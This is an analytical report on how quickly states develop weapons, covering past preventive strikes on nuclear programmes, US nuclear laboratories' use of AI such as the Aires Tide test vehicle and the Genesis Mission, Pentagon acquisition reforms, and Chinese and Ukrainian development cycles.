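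In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs sent the Pentagon's civilian leaders a list of ways to coerce China, from propaganda and sabotage to air attack and even a tactical nuclear weapon. But their acting chairman, Curtis LeMay, called open military force unrealistic. He warned that if the United States acted alone, China might retaliate and the fighting could spread, though the prospects would be better with Soviet approval. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, raised the matter with the Soviet ambassador in May 1963, without success. When an American envoy tried again in July, Khrushchev showed no interest and predicted that a China with nuclear weapons would become "more restrained".

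Kennedy then discussed a commando raid with Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, but asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly that far inland without being shot down. In December the Joint Chiefs finished a plan for conventional bombing, but it required so many flights that they proposed studying a nuclear attack on the same sites.

Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, was the first to analyse carefully whether attacking China's nuclear sites made sense. In 1963 he concluded that a few Chinese bombs would not change the balance of power, because the United States could strike China, which could not strike back at American territory. In April 1964 he estimated that an attack would delay China's program by perhaps four or five years. It might miss undiscovered sites, and China would probably rebuild underground. On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson accepted his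 advisers' view that it was better to let the test happen than to attack without provocation. An election was weeks away, and he badly wanted to avoid a war with China over Vietnam. Ten days later Bundy approached the Soviet ambassador one last time, but the ambassador took a Chinese bomb for granted.

The intelligence behind all this was poor. CIA analysts assumed that China would use plutonium and believed that its only plutonium reactor was at Baotou. They described the uranium plant at Lanzhou as behind schedule, although it had been producing bomb-grade uranium since January 1964. In August they expected no test before the end of the year. On 15 October they said a test could come at any time but would probably come within six to eight months. China exploded a uranium bomb the next day. A raid on the supposed reactor at Baotou would have left the uranium plant untouched.

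Burr and Richelson conclude that an attack would have done far more harm than good. China's later caution supports their conclusion, but leaders in 1964 could not be sure that China would be cautious. After the test, George Rathjens, a US arms control official, objected that Robert Johnson had given too little weight to the possibility that an attack might discourage other countries from building bombs.

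Robert Johnson's estimate of four or five years is also relevant to AI-accelerated development. If AI helped a bombed state redesign and rebuild its programme faster, the same raid would delay the programme less and be less worth its risks. The effect might be small for nuclear programmes, because building plants and producing material take most of the time.

### Did bombing Osirak work?

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad. *The Begin Doctrine*, published by the Israeli research institute INSS, credits this raid and a similar one in Syria in 2007 with delaying both countries' nuclear programmes far longer than technical problems would have. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, doubts that the Osirak raid delayed Iraq much, partly because the reactor was poorly equipped to make plutonium.

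Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak*, which draws on new Iraqi sources, finds that the raid forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route to a bomb. But the attack also triggered a covert weapons programme where none had existed. Ten years later, despite gross inefficiency, the country was on the threshold of being able to build nuclear weapons.

The disagreement is about what Iraq would have done if Israel had not bombed the reactor. The raid may have delayed a bomb that Saddam Hussein would have sought anyway, or it may have persuaded him to seek one and so created the danger it was meant to remove. Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed stopped the programme, so nobody can say how it would have ended. Reiter also used new evidence from Iraqi scientists, and neither he nor Braut-Hegghammer found the raid a clear success. The strike on Syria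 looks more successful because Syria is not known to have built a replacement reactor, but the country soon fell into civil war, which would have made rebuilding hard anyway.

### The strikes on Iran

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined with its largest bunker-busting bombs. The war lasted twelve days. Iran then restricted access by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites. On 28 February 2026, Israel and the United States attacked Iran again.

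The Indian Express' *The status of Iran's nuclear programme* reported that President Trump spoke of removing "imminent threats" and that his envoy had claimed Iran was probably a week away from having material for a bomb. Independent experts rejected the envoy's claim. Both statements used the language of preemptive attack, but stopping a nuclear programme is a preventive aim.

According to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing the damage to the nuclear programme*, the strikes probably destroyed many of Iran's roughly 18,000 working centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and its only plant for turning uranium into the gas the centrifuges need. Israel also killed an estimated 11 to 20 nuclear scientists. But about 441 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for nine or ten bombs if enriched further, probably survived. The IAEA believes much of it is buried at a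 bombed site in Isfahan.

Nobody outside Iran can check its uranium stockpile. In June 2026 the IAEA said in a confidential report that it had no information about it, according to Associated Press' *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026). In November the agency still could not verify Iran's underground enrichment plant, International Business Times' *UN Nuclear Watchdog Cannot Verify Iran's Underground Nuclear Plant* (2026) reported. By then Trump had ruled out the need for a nuclear deal, and Iranian officials had refused to send the uranium abroad.

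The strikes thus slowed the programme and made what was left of it harder to observe. A rival that can't observe a programme may attack on suspicion, and a second attack did follow a period without full inspections, although the two governments also had other quarrels with Iran. Many more people died than at Osirak. The New Arab's *UN unable to inspect Iran nuclear sites after US-Israeli attacks* reported at least 8,000 deaths in the war that began in February. Iran's ability to retaliate with missiles, which it had already used in 2025, did not deter the second attack.

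### When do states attack a weapons programme?

For *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. Using statistical tests, they found that such cases were more likely if the two states had fought before, if the target had a highly autocratic government, or if the two states' foreign policy interests diverged. All three conditions applied to Israel and Iran by 2025, so the pattern also fits a case outside the period they studied.

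In an earlier version of the work, Fuhrmann and Kreps reported that neither the prospect of retaliation nor international condemnation seemed to deter attackers. Individual cases fit poorly with this finding. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann writes that the United States refrained from bombing China and North Korea partly because of the military costs, and that India did not bomb a Pakistani enrichment plant in the 1980s partly because it feared condemnation. The mismatch may arise partly because the data include attacks that states only considered. A government that draws up a plan and drops it because of the risks still counts as a positive case.

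Fuhrmann lists more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which states targeted nuclear sites. Most of the attacks, including the Allied raids on a heavy water plant in occupied Norway, came during wars that were already under way, and he finds only a handful outside such wars. Indira Gandhi approved a strike on the Pakistani plant but called it off at the last minute. Sobek, Foster and Robison compared nuclear programmes with the outbreak of military conflict of any kind. They expected slow progress towards a bomb to give states time and reason to settle disputes by force, and their results supported this.

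There have been so few attacks that one or two new cases could change a statistical result. The list of attacks that states considered but did not carry out is also incomplete, because it depends on which archives are open. The interview that describes Kennedy's thoughts about an anonymous aircraft stayed secret until 1994, and as late as 1988 Bundy dismissed the whole discussion as talk. *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019) argues that scholars have not fully explained even some of the most important American decisions about nuclear weapons, which are among the best documented.

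There is no comparable study of attacks on programmes for other weapons. Britain bombed the German rocket centre at Peenemünde in 1943, but the two countries were already at war. Rivals may be much less willing to start a war over a faster missile or a better sensor than over a first atomic bomb. They would also find targets harder to identify. Reactors and enrichment plants take years to build and show up in aerial photographs, while a team that designs weapons on computers can work in an ordinary office and keep copies of its files elsewhere.

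## What are US nuclear weapons laboratories doing with AI?

US officials speak openly about using AI to produce new nuclear weapons faster, partly because they want rivals to hear it, though they keep warhead designs secret. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore design the nuclear parts of American warheads, and Sandia engineers most of the other parts. All three laboratories work for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency within the Department of Energy. The Pentagon develops the missiles and aircraft that carry the warheads.

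Computers were central to this work long before current AI models. The laboratories have run weapons simulations on some of the world's fastest machines for about 30 years under stockpile stewardship, the programme that maintains warheads without explosive tests. In Scientific American's *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*, Herbert Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, therefore sees AI as the next step in a long progression. NNSA's *AI National Defense Strategy* (2024) already included faster design of future warheads as an objective.

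### From Venado to the Genesis Mission

In January 2025 Los Alamos announced that OpenAI's reasoning models would run on Venado, one of the laboratory's supercomputers. The Albuquerque Journal reported that up to 15,000 government scientists would have access. The laboratory moved Venado to a classified network, and by August the machine was running o3, then OpenAI's latest reasoning model. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) gave studying ageing plutonium and protecting against biological threats as example uses, and did not mention designing new weapons.

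Bob Webster, who directs the weapons programme at Los Alamos, told an industry conference in January 2026 that his staff wanted to ask the AI questions they would not ask on an open network, "because it might actually get the answer right", according to Wilden's *At Nuclear Deterrence Summit, Lab Directors Frame Regulatory Reform As Key*.

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. It directs the Department of Energy to connect its supercomputers, AI models and scientific data, with the goal of doubling the productivity of American research within a decade, according to POWER's *INL Enlists NVIDIA on 'PROMETHEUS' AI Effort to Halve Nuclear Deployment Timelines*. In February 2026 the department published 26 challenges for the mission.

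Scientific American counts seven of the 26 as dealing with nuclear weapons and national security. Three concern threats from others: detecting a nuclear attack, tracing where radioactive material came from, and spotting illicit movements of it. The other four concern the American arsenal. The department wants AI to search decades of records from weapons tests and experiments, some of them handwritten. It also wants AI to schedule and steer laboratory experiments, help plan safety at hazardous production sites, and speed up the handover of a design from the laboratory to the factory.

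The handover could greatly affect how long the development cycle takes, because production is one of its slowest stages. NNSA has been working since 2023 to link requirements, simulations and factory data across its sites, and it is testing the system on the W93, a new warhead for submarine missiles. Speakers at the January conference said AI was already reducing routine paperwork and starting to help with more complex work on secure networks, but much of the infrastructure did not yet exist.

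Much of Genesis is civilian. *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission* (Horwath, 2026) reports that the two laboratories will lead 13 projects on subjects such as fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals. However, better particle accelerators or factories can also help weapons designers, which blurs the boundary between civilian and military work.

Other companies have followed OpenAI. In December 2025 the Energy Department signed agreements with 24 organisations, including Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, according to ExecutiveGov's *INL, NVIDIA Partner to Advance AI-Driven Nuclear Deployment*. The following month NNSA hired Amazon to connect its AI services with the weapons laboratories' supercomputers. In *Remarks at SW21*, a speech to a strategic weapons conference, NNSA's head, Brandon Williams, put the agency's 2026 spending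 on AI at $600 million. NNSA also plans two more supercomputers at Los Alamos, for 2027 and 2028, which it says will cut the time needed for discoveries from months to minutes (NNSA, 2026). The War Department has separate agreements with eight companies, but it says these are for operational use.

Williams says the government has little choice but to buy from industry, which spends far more on AI than the government can. FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* reports that he no longer thinks Washington can set the pace of AI development. The laboratories therefore depend on models from companies that also sell to customers around the world. Their own advantage is the classified data and very large computers they can combine with those models.

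### A test vehicle in five months

The laboratories' most prominent result is Aires Tide, an 11-foot cone that carries instruments. Such vehicles measure the heat and vibration that a nuclear weapon would be exposed to on its way to a target. NNSA (2026) announced Aires Tide on 24 June and claimed that its development was seven times faster and 15 times cheaper than with traditional manufacturing.

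Williams described the design process in an essay for War on the Rocks. Engineers entered the specifications for the vehicle and its payload, and a commercial AI model produced thousands of possible designs. Simulations on El Capitan, Livermore's largest supercomputer, narrowed these down. The engineers and the model then refined the remaining designs over several rounds, and people made the final choice. A plant in Albuquerque printed the metal body as seven nested pieces in less than six days, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests*.

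NNSA says its scientists carried out two successful tests in May, dropping the vehicle from 32,000 feet over an Army range in Utah. Sandia describes one drop, on 19 May, of a half-size version carried up by a balloon. The accounts also differ on how much the AI did. Williams calls the AI the vehicle's principal designer. Sandia says AI tools designed the internal structure, including the positions of parts, and helped researchers deal with heat and stress.

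NNSA gives no baseline for its sevenfold gain, but Sandia says researchers designed, built and tested several vehicles between October 2025 and March 2026, a process that would normally take about two years. Five months instead of 24 is a gain of nearly five times. For a sevenfold gain, the normal process would have to take almost three years.

The cost figures don't quite match either. Williams says a conventional test vehicle costs $1–2 million and estimates "perhaps a tenfold reduction" in the cost of each flight test. This estimated saving may be lower than NNSA's because a test also needs a range and a crew, which cost the same however the vehicle was designed.

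Even with a good baseline, these figures would not show how much AI contributed, because the team changed its manufacturing method at the same time. Sandia says that printing the pieces together instead of one at a time saved significant time and money. Isolating AI's contribution would require a comparison with a team that had the same printer but no AI. AI would account for two of the 19 months saved if that team had needed seven months, and for 15 if it had needed 20.

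Kansas City National Security Campus' *KCNSC manufactures critical payload vehicle for test rocket* describes a test vehicle that Los Alamos flew in June 2025, from a programme that already aimed at quick development. The time and cost of that vehicle may be a better baseline for measuring the benefit of AI than an average for traditional work.

NNSA presents Aires Tide as the first tangible demonstration of Genesis, but work on it began several weeks before Trump signed the order. *NNSA's Brandon Williams Urges Faster AI Procurement Under Genesis Mission* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the secure Amazon cloud that will host the agency's first Genesis workloads came into use only after the drops. The project mostly shows what the laboratories could do with supercomputers they already had.

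Aires Tide is not a weapon, and Sandia does not intend to produce it. It has no nuclear explosive, so its designers avoided much of the work that makes warheads slow to develop. Nobody has to certify that it will still work after decades in storage. It also falls from 32,000 feet, so it faces much milder conditions than a warhead returning from space.

Its purpose still makes it relevant to weapons. The laboratories have to fit their flight tests into the armed services' crowded schedule. With cheap vehicles of their own, they could test more often and shorten one of the slowest parts of the development cycle. The laboratories can't simply replace these flights with simulations, because they use flight data to improve the simulations, as an engineer explains in Sandia National Laboratories' *Sounding rocket test helps design components for new weapon system*.

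### Where does the 20-fold gain come from?

Los Alamos and Livermore both say they have made warhead design calculations 20 times faster, according to the Los Alamos Study Group's *U.S. nuclear warhead agency to "go fast" to fill "deterrence gaps"* (2026). The Study Group is a New Mexico organisation that campaigns against new warheads. Its director, Greg Mello, attended the January conference where the laboratories spoke.

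According to Mello's earlier notes in the Los Alamos Study Group's *Bulletin 373* (2026), Livermore attributed its gain to El Capitan, while Los Alamos expected a comparable gain from combining AI with Venado. Mello cautioned that exact quotations in these notes needed checking.

In SIGNAL Media's *The LLNL Recruits Emerging Technologies for Nuclear Missile Modernization*, Brad Wallin, who manages Livermore's weapons programme, says the El Capitan supercomputer is about 20 times faster than the laboratory's previous machine. Nextgov's *Lawrence Livermore's El Capitan supercomputer is officially fastest in the world* (2024) gave the same ratio. Wallin adds that Livermore did not buy El Capitan for AI and is only now starting to explore AI on it, so the 20-fold gain comes from faster hardware.

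The figure of a 20-fold gain at Los Alamos comes from Mello's account. Wilden, who reported on the same conference, quotes Webster on Venado but does not mention the gain.

If all three years of design in the invented ten-year programme became 20 times faster, the programme would still take 7.15 years, only slightly less than the 7.3 years with a tenfold gain. Calculations are also only part of design. If they took up half of the design time, making them 20 times faster would shorten the programme to about 8.6 years.

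AI could shorten some of the remaining design work. For example, the Multi-Agent Design Assistant used in Livermore's fusion research turns a plain-language request into the input for a physics simulation, runs the simulation and collects the results. Nuclear Engineering International reported that researchers could spend days or weeks setting up such jobs by hand, whereas the assistant lets them explore thousands of variations in parallel. If warhead designers have a similar tool, it might help them more than a faster supercomputer, which alone would not save that human labour.

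### Can a new warhead take five years instead of ten?

In 2025 NNSA created a Rapid Capabilities Team to cut the time it takes to field a new nuclear weapon from ten years to between three and five, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Rapid Capabilities for Nuclear Deterrence*. The range may reflect two end points, since Mello's notes from the conference describe a three-year development cycle followed by two years until the weapon first enters service. Williams says the team aims to provide two new nuclear capabilities by 2028.

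Recent programmes have taken much longer. NNSA began work on the B61-12 bomb in 2008, finished the first one in 2021 and the last in 2024. An upgrade of the W88 submarine warhead took 13 years from the start of development engineering to the last unit. Williams blames this on a culture built around maintaining old weapons, but says the engineers did magnificent work.

Using AI in design would not be enough to meet the team's goal if production took as long as before, so the team is choosing weapons that factories can make quickly. According to Mello's notes, it is also considering making weapons in batches of tens instead of hundreds, which would shorten production further.

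As far as officials have said, AI had little to do with the speed of one of NNSA's fastest recent programmes, the B61-13 bomb. The agency finished the first one in spring 2025, almost a year ahead of schedule. Williams credits managers who told their staff to accept more risk. Mello heard at the conference that NNSA was also able to skip some flight tests because the bomb is closely based on the B61-12.

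Kimberly Budil, Livermore's director, said regulatory reform had been the biggest thing for her laboratory (Salem, 2026, *Kim Budil*). The Energy Department is reviewing about 80 of its orders to remove requirements that cause unnecessary cost and delay. Some of these changes could make the work more dangerous. Los Alamos has raised its annual limit on workers' radiation exposure fivefold, to the federal maximum, the Los Alamos Study Group reports. A rival government could also speed up its programme by accepting more risk, with or without AI.

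*U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production* (Liang, 2026) reports figures from NNSA's budget request for fiscal 2027, which give a sense of scale.

| Work | Fiscal 2026 | Request for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid and advanced capabilities | $305 million | $499 million |
| Warhead for the LRSO cruise missile | $1.3 billion | $1.0 billion |
| W87-1 warhead for the Sentinel missile | $649 million | $913 million |
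| W93 warhead for submarine missiles | $807 million | $1.1 billion |
| Plutonium production | $3.4 billion | $4.9 billion |
| All nuclear weapons activities | $24.2 billion | $27.4 billion |

The rapid programme would grow by more than 60 percent but would still receive less than 2 percent of the money for weapons. NNSA also wants $100 million for a new "futures program", which probably includes a bomb for use against deeply buried targets. Congress supports the general direction and, in the defence act for fiscal 2026, ordered NNSA to set up a rapid capabilities programme.

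David Beck, who runs NNSA's weapons programmes, set more detailed goals in a memo of 11 February 2026, which the Los Alamos Study Group obtained and published. Beck wants at least two novel "Rapid Capability" weapons to have moved into production by the end of 2028. He also wants modular, reusable designs that would let NNSA modify future weapons within years instead of decades. In the Study Group's summary, AI appears only as one way to cut indirect costs by 20 percent.

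Beck's goals for plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear warheads, may be harder to meet. He wants Los Alamos to sustain production of at least 60 a year, although Mello finds the memo unclear about when the laboratory must reach that rate. By Mello's account, the laboratory made one the year before and hoped to reach 30 a year by 2028.

A second pit factory, in South Carolina, is not due to be finished until September 2035. *NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount* (Liang, 2026), drawing on a GAO review, reports that plants for processing uranium and lithium are running about six years late. NNSA could avoid some of these delays by reusing old parts or making only a few weapons. But if it wanted many new warheads, it would have to wait for the factories even if it could design the warheads faster.

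Lyons (2026), who supports a stronger arsenal, warns in *Beyond Strategic Sufficiency* that nuclear modernisation is still a long process and that rising costs and other bottlenecks could slow it further.

### Would faster weapons discourage rivals?

Williams describes US competition with Russia and China as a "capabilities race", centred on advanced science and manufacturing, rather than an arms race. A state that builds a novel nuclear weapon hopes to gain an advantage before its rivals can respond. If the United States could field a tailored response in three years instead of ten, the advantage would be brief, and the weapon might not be worth building. On this reasoning, the ability to respond quickly could deter rivals even if the United States never used it.

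Williams's "capabilities race" is what scholars call a qualitative arms race. Huntington thought such races safer because they tend towards parity, but Williams does not seek parity. He said in his speech that the United States should deliver weapons "at a pace that our enemies cannot hope to match". A rival that believed him would expect to fall further behind every year. The devastation of nuclear war makes a preventive attack unlikely, but the rival would still have a strong reason to build more weapons before the gap widened.

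The best evidence for Williams's position comes from after the Cold War, when, he says, only the United States paused its nuclear modernisation for a long time, and its rivals expanded their arsenals anyway. If he is right, American restraint was not enough to make them hold back, but this does not mean that faster American weapons development would make them do so. The United States has responded to Russian and Chinese weapons by trying to build its own faster, and Williams does not explain why Russia and China would respond to American weapons any differently.

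Mello calls the plans in Beck's memo "arms racing, pure and simple" and predicts that Russia and China will react, leaving the United States less safe. According to his notes, NNSA officials expected two decades of arms racing. This conflicts with Williams's denial, but Mello is paraphrasing the officials and is a committed opponent of the programme.

The four weapons surprises of the twentieth century support Mello's prediction, since the rival built the same kind of weapon within about five years each time. But those cases could not include weapons that a state decided not to build because it expected a quick response, so Williams's kind of deterrence could work and leave little evidence.

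Mello also objects to NNSA's secrecy. He says it now tells the public almost nothing about new weapons, and he believes it tells Congress little more. Secrecy matters for stability because a rival has to guess what the rapid programme will produce. A few dozen new warheads would hardly change a balance that already involves thousands, unless they threatened something the rival needs for retaliation, such as a buried command post. A rival with little information may assume that they do.

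CSIS's *Trump's New Nuclear Architecture for Modernization and Arms Control* argues that the United States may need a larger and more varied arsenal, and that it should at the same time pursue agreements with Russia and China to limit nuclear competition. Webster, at Los Alamos, has said that American modernisation must take account of how the rest of the world will react.

It is too early to tell how Russia and China will respond to the use of AI in the American laboratories. Mello cited no statement from either government to support his prediction. Williams gave no example in his speech of AI use in a Russian or Chinese weapons laboratory, so his audience could not judge whether the United States is ahead. Britain and France also maintain their warheads without explosive tests and have similar reasons to use AI, but the American announcements do not compare the US laboratories with theirs.

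Rivals may also react to NNSA's claims before any new weapon exists. If Russian or Chinese planners believe the United States can now develop weapons seven times faster, they may prepare for warheads that American factories cannot deliver. Khrushchev's boasts about Soviet missiles helped cause a similar error in Washington. Rivals know that NNSA wants to sound fast, but most of the evidence they would need to discount its claims is classified.

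## Which governments are trying to develop weapons faster?

Outside the nuclear laboratories, the United States, China, Ukraine, Russia, Britain and NATO are all trying to get new weapons sooner. Few rely mainly on AI. They have saved, or hope to save, time mostly through quicker contracts, fewer approvals, easier access to test ranges and closer contact between engineers and soldiers. The Pentagon has made the boldest claim for AI but has published very little about the results.

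### Intelligence into weapons "in hours"

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), signed an AI strategy that launched seven "pace-setting projects" (Department of War, 2026). One of them, Open Arsenal, is meant to speed up the development of weapons from technical intelligence, which is information about an enemy's equipment, such as a captured drone or recorded radar signals. Hegseth described the aim as "turning intel into weapons in hours not years".

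Hegseth did not say what would count as a weapon. A team that learned how an enemy jammer works might well rewrite a drone's software within hours, and AI could help with that, but a new missile would still need parts, flight tests and a factory. If the promise covers only software, it is plausible but much narrower than it sounds.

Each project had six months, until 9 July 2026, to give its military users a first demonstration. Hegseth also ordered monthly reports with measurements of cycle time, which go to senior Pentagon officials but not to the public. Two months before the deadline, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer described the projects to Congress in *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026). He wrote that Open Arsenal breaks down barriers between data that the armed forces and the intelligence agencies hold under separate laws, but he gave no cycle time and named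 no weapon. His office, the CDAO, also backed a four-day hackathon in San Diego in June, at which military staff and technology companies were to build working software for projects that included Open Arsenal. So far, Open Arsenal appears to be mostly about data and software.

Stanley reported larger gains in contracting and targeting. His office can now award some contracts in as little as 45 days instead of years, and he said that AI had cut the time to process targets in the war with Iran from days to seconds. Faster targeting helps a military use its existing weapons but doesn't speed up the development of new ones.

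The strategy's rules on risk could affect development more directly. Hegseth wants the newest AI models in use within 30 days of their public release. He also set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not fixed by law, and named testing and certification among the areas where obstacles must be removed. He wrote that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend. Waivers could save more time than better design software, but more faults would then reach the troops.

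### The reforms of November 2025

Two months before the AI strategy, Hegseth announced an overhaul of how the Pentagon buys weapons. According to Rev's transcript, *Hegseth at National War College*, he opened with an attack on Pentagon bureaucracy, then revealed that he was quoting a speech Donald Rumsfeld gave on 10 September 2001. He meant to show that the problem was old, and the quotation also shows how little earlier reformers had achieved.

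Hegseth abolished the system for approving what a new weapon must do, which often took more than 300 days to approve a single document. He told officials to accept an "85% solution" now and improve it later. He said the Pentagon would "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk", meaning it would tolerate more failed projects so that soldiers would not have to fight with old equipment. The Department of War's *Secretary of War Announces Acquisition Reform* lists three memoranda that put the changes into effect, which cover buying weapons, setting requirements and selling arms to allies.

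The US Department of War's detailed plan, the *Acquisition Transformation Strategy*, aims first to field technology faster than adversaries do. Officials plan to sign longer contracts, bring in more suppliers, cut regulations, build more test ranges and employ fewer managers to oversee tests. They plan to make modest use of AI, mainly to reduce paperwork and help plan purchases. The plan also calls for engineers to use physics-based computer models more, as the best-run programmes did long before the current AI models existed.

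Eliminating the 300-day approval would shorten a 12-year programme by about 7 percent. Rob Wittman, a Republican congressman, promised a much larger saving at a defence forum. According to the Reagan Foundation's transcript, he said that writing requirements and fielding a system takes 800 to 900 days on average, and that the defence act for fiscal 2026 would cut this to between 90 and 120. Major programmes take more than 12 years, so his figure can't include the whole development of a large weapon. It probably covers the procedures around development, and cutting those as much as he expects would save roughly two years.

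The clearest gain so far is in testing. In August 2026 the US Army opened five ranges to companies that develop missiles, drones and anti-drone weapons, including companies without a military contract. *Army moves to speed weapons development, battlefield deployment* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that the Army promises access within 30 days, instead of the 12 to 18 months companies had been waiting. One company had already tested a cruise missile in Morocco under the scheme.

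A simple change in who may use a test range could save a company 11 to 17 months, if the company had nothing else to do while it waited. That is between a third and a half of the 2.7 years saved by making design ten times faster in the hypothetical ten-year programme. The change needs no AI, though it would also make faster design tools more useful.

### Has the Pentagon become faster?

The average delivery time for major programmes was still getting longer when GAO published its audit in July 2026. The expected average for programmes that have not yet delivered is 149 months, which is probably too low. Eight programmes had postponed tests or production decisions in the previous year without moving their delivery dates, and six had no current delivery date.

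Most of these data come from 2025 or earlier, so they serve only as a baseline for judging the reforms. Some findings are still discouraging. Most programmes told GAO they had staffing problems, and most were not replacing people who had left. Few had built a digital twin to the standard of leading companies. A digital twin is a computer model that engineers keep up to date with data from the real system. AI tools need this kind of data, and many programmes would have little to supply.

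The reforms may also conflict with each other. The Pentagon accepted GAO's advice that fast-track programmes should start with mature technologies. But its strategy suggests that, during rapid prototyping, officials could limit readiness checks to how well the parts work together. That could let immature technologies into these programmes.

Stopping bad projects early may matter as much as speeding up good ones. In a separate June 2026 report, GAO argued that the Pentagon sets up programmes to "fail slow", because officials have reasons to sign huge contracts and commit the money quickly before another programme gets it. The ground control system for GPS satellites had taken 13 years and cost more than $7 billion when the Air Force's acquisition chief recommended cancelling it. The Army spent more than seven years on a light tank before ending it. Hegseth's reforms would let managers move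 money between projects more freely, which should make it easier to cancel failing ones.

Smith (2026), in *Pentagon Accelerates Low-Cost Strike Weapons Push Through New Commercial Partnerships*, reported that the Pentagon had reached agreements with four companies that should lead to more than 10,000 cheap cruise missiles over three years from 2027. A fifth company could supply more than 12,000 hypersonic missiles over five years if they pass their tests and Congress pays for them. Arms Control Today's *Pentagon, Congress Push Military Acquisition Changes* noted that the Pentagon has also begun to use the new acquisition methods for a nuclear-capable sea-launched cruise missile and some missile defences.

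### China sets directions, not deadlines

Chinese official texts call for faster modernisation but rarely say how long a weapon should take to develop. The government's 2019 defence white paper described war as moving towards "informationized" forms, which depend on networks and data, and intelligent warfare as "on the horizon". Chinese officers call this next stage "intelligentized" warfare. They expect to use AI in sensors, command posts and weapons, so the idea concerns how the army will fight much more than how engineers will design its equipment.

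In its five-year plan for 2021 to 2025, China aimed to replace old weapons and develop intelligent ones more quickly. In October 2025, the Communist Party's leadership published its proposals for the 2026 to 2030 plan, which include faster growth of unmanned and intelligent forces and of the means to counter them.

Chinese leaders also want the armed forces to draw on civilian companies and universities, a policy called military-civil fusion. The State Council's 2017 AI plan applied the policy to AI and set the goal of leading the world in the field by 2030. These texts support the claim that Beijing wants a leading position in AI and wants its armed forces to benefit. American officials often cite them as proof of a drive for military supremacy, which is a stronger claim than the texts support.

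Some evidence suggests that the policy works. In 2025 researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined notices of AI contracts that the Chinese military had awarded in 2023 and 2024, and found that private firms and civilian universities had won work alongside the state arms companies. The notices can't show whether any weapon arrived sooner as a result.

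Chinese engineers have described a few uses of AI in weapons design. In a paper reported by the South China Morning Post in 2023, engineers at a state institute in Wuhan that designs warships claimed that an AI system laid out a ship's electrical system in a day, a task that would take people nearly a year. In 2025 the same newspaper reported that a chief designer at the Shenyang institute responsible for several Chinese fighter aircraft was using DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, in research for new aircraft. He spoke of freeing his staff from tedious work but gave no figure for the time saved.

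Both accounts come from people describing their own tools. The electrical layout is also only one of many tasks in designing a ship, and other teams can work at the same time, so saving a year on it may not bring the ship into service a year earlier. China's large commercial shipyards have probably contributed more to its navy's rapid growth than these tools have.

Outsiders also see more of China's successes than its failures. China shows new aircraft and missiles in parades but publishes nothing like the American audits, which list delays and cancellations. Observers who compare GAO's reports with these parades will tend to overestimate how much faster China is.

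### Weeks and months in Ukraine

Weapons development cycles are shortest in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Both sides use enormous numbers of small drones that pilots steer by radio while watching video from an onboard camera, and each side tries to jam the other's radio links. When jamming gets worse on one frequency, a workshop can move its drones to another within days or weeks, and the enemy then adjusts its jammers.

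Western weapons have suffered from the same process. Daniel Patt, of the Hudson Institute, told Congress in March 2024 that Excalibur, an American satellite-guided artillery shell, at first hit its targets in Ukraine about 70 percent of the time, but only 6 percent of the time after six weeks of Russian jamming. The Washington Post, which saw Ukrainian assessments, reported a decline over several months in 2023. By either account, Russia defeated the shell in far less time than the United States took to develop it.

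Larger changes take longer, as the spread of fibre-optic drones shows. The pilot steers these drones through a thin cable that unwinds behind them, so there is no radio link to jam.

- In March 2024 a Ukrainian radio specialist described a captured Russian drone of this kind.
- In August 2024 Russian units began to use them in earnest against the Ukrainian force that had entered Russia's Kursk region.
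- By the end of 2024 Ukrainian companies were demonstrating their own versions.
- In early 2025 both armies were hanging nets over supply roads to catch drones that they could no longer jam.

Ukraine took about nine months to go from the first captured example to its own demonstrations, or about four months from the start of heavy Russian use. That is extremely fast by peacetime standards, but still months rather than weeks. The most widely used countermeasure was netting, which is very simple.

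AI had no obvious part in any of these steps. Ukrainian and Russian engineers put AI into drones, for example to keep a drone on course for its target after the radio link fails, but this doesn't show how quickly they designed the drones. Engineers on both sides presumably also use AI to write code, but nobody has published a measurement of how much time this saves.

Short supply chains and direct feedback explain the speed of drone development much better. A small drone is made largely of commercial parts, many of them Chinese, and a workshop near the front can rebuild one overnight. Pilots can report the next day whether the change worked. In 2023 the Ukrainian government set up Brave1, an organisation that funds and tests new military technology. It later added an online market where units can order drones directly, partly with points they earn for confirmed hits. Russia relied more on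 large state orders at first, but in 2024 it created Rubikon, a drone organisation that has combat units and also tests equipment and tactics.

American officials want to copy Ukraine's fast drone development. Stanley told Congress that Ukraine now makes millions of drones a year, many for less than $1,000 each, and that the ability to find and fix problems quickly matters even more than the low price. Much of that ability depends on conditions the Pentagon does not have in peacetime. Ukrainian workshops can test their drones every day against an enemy trying to defeat them, and they lose little money when one fails. Nuclear missiles and submarines don't get daily testing in combat, and their failures are expensive.

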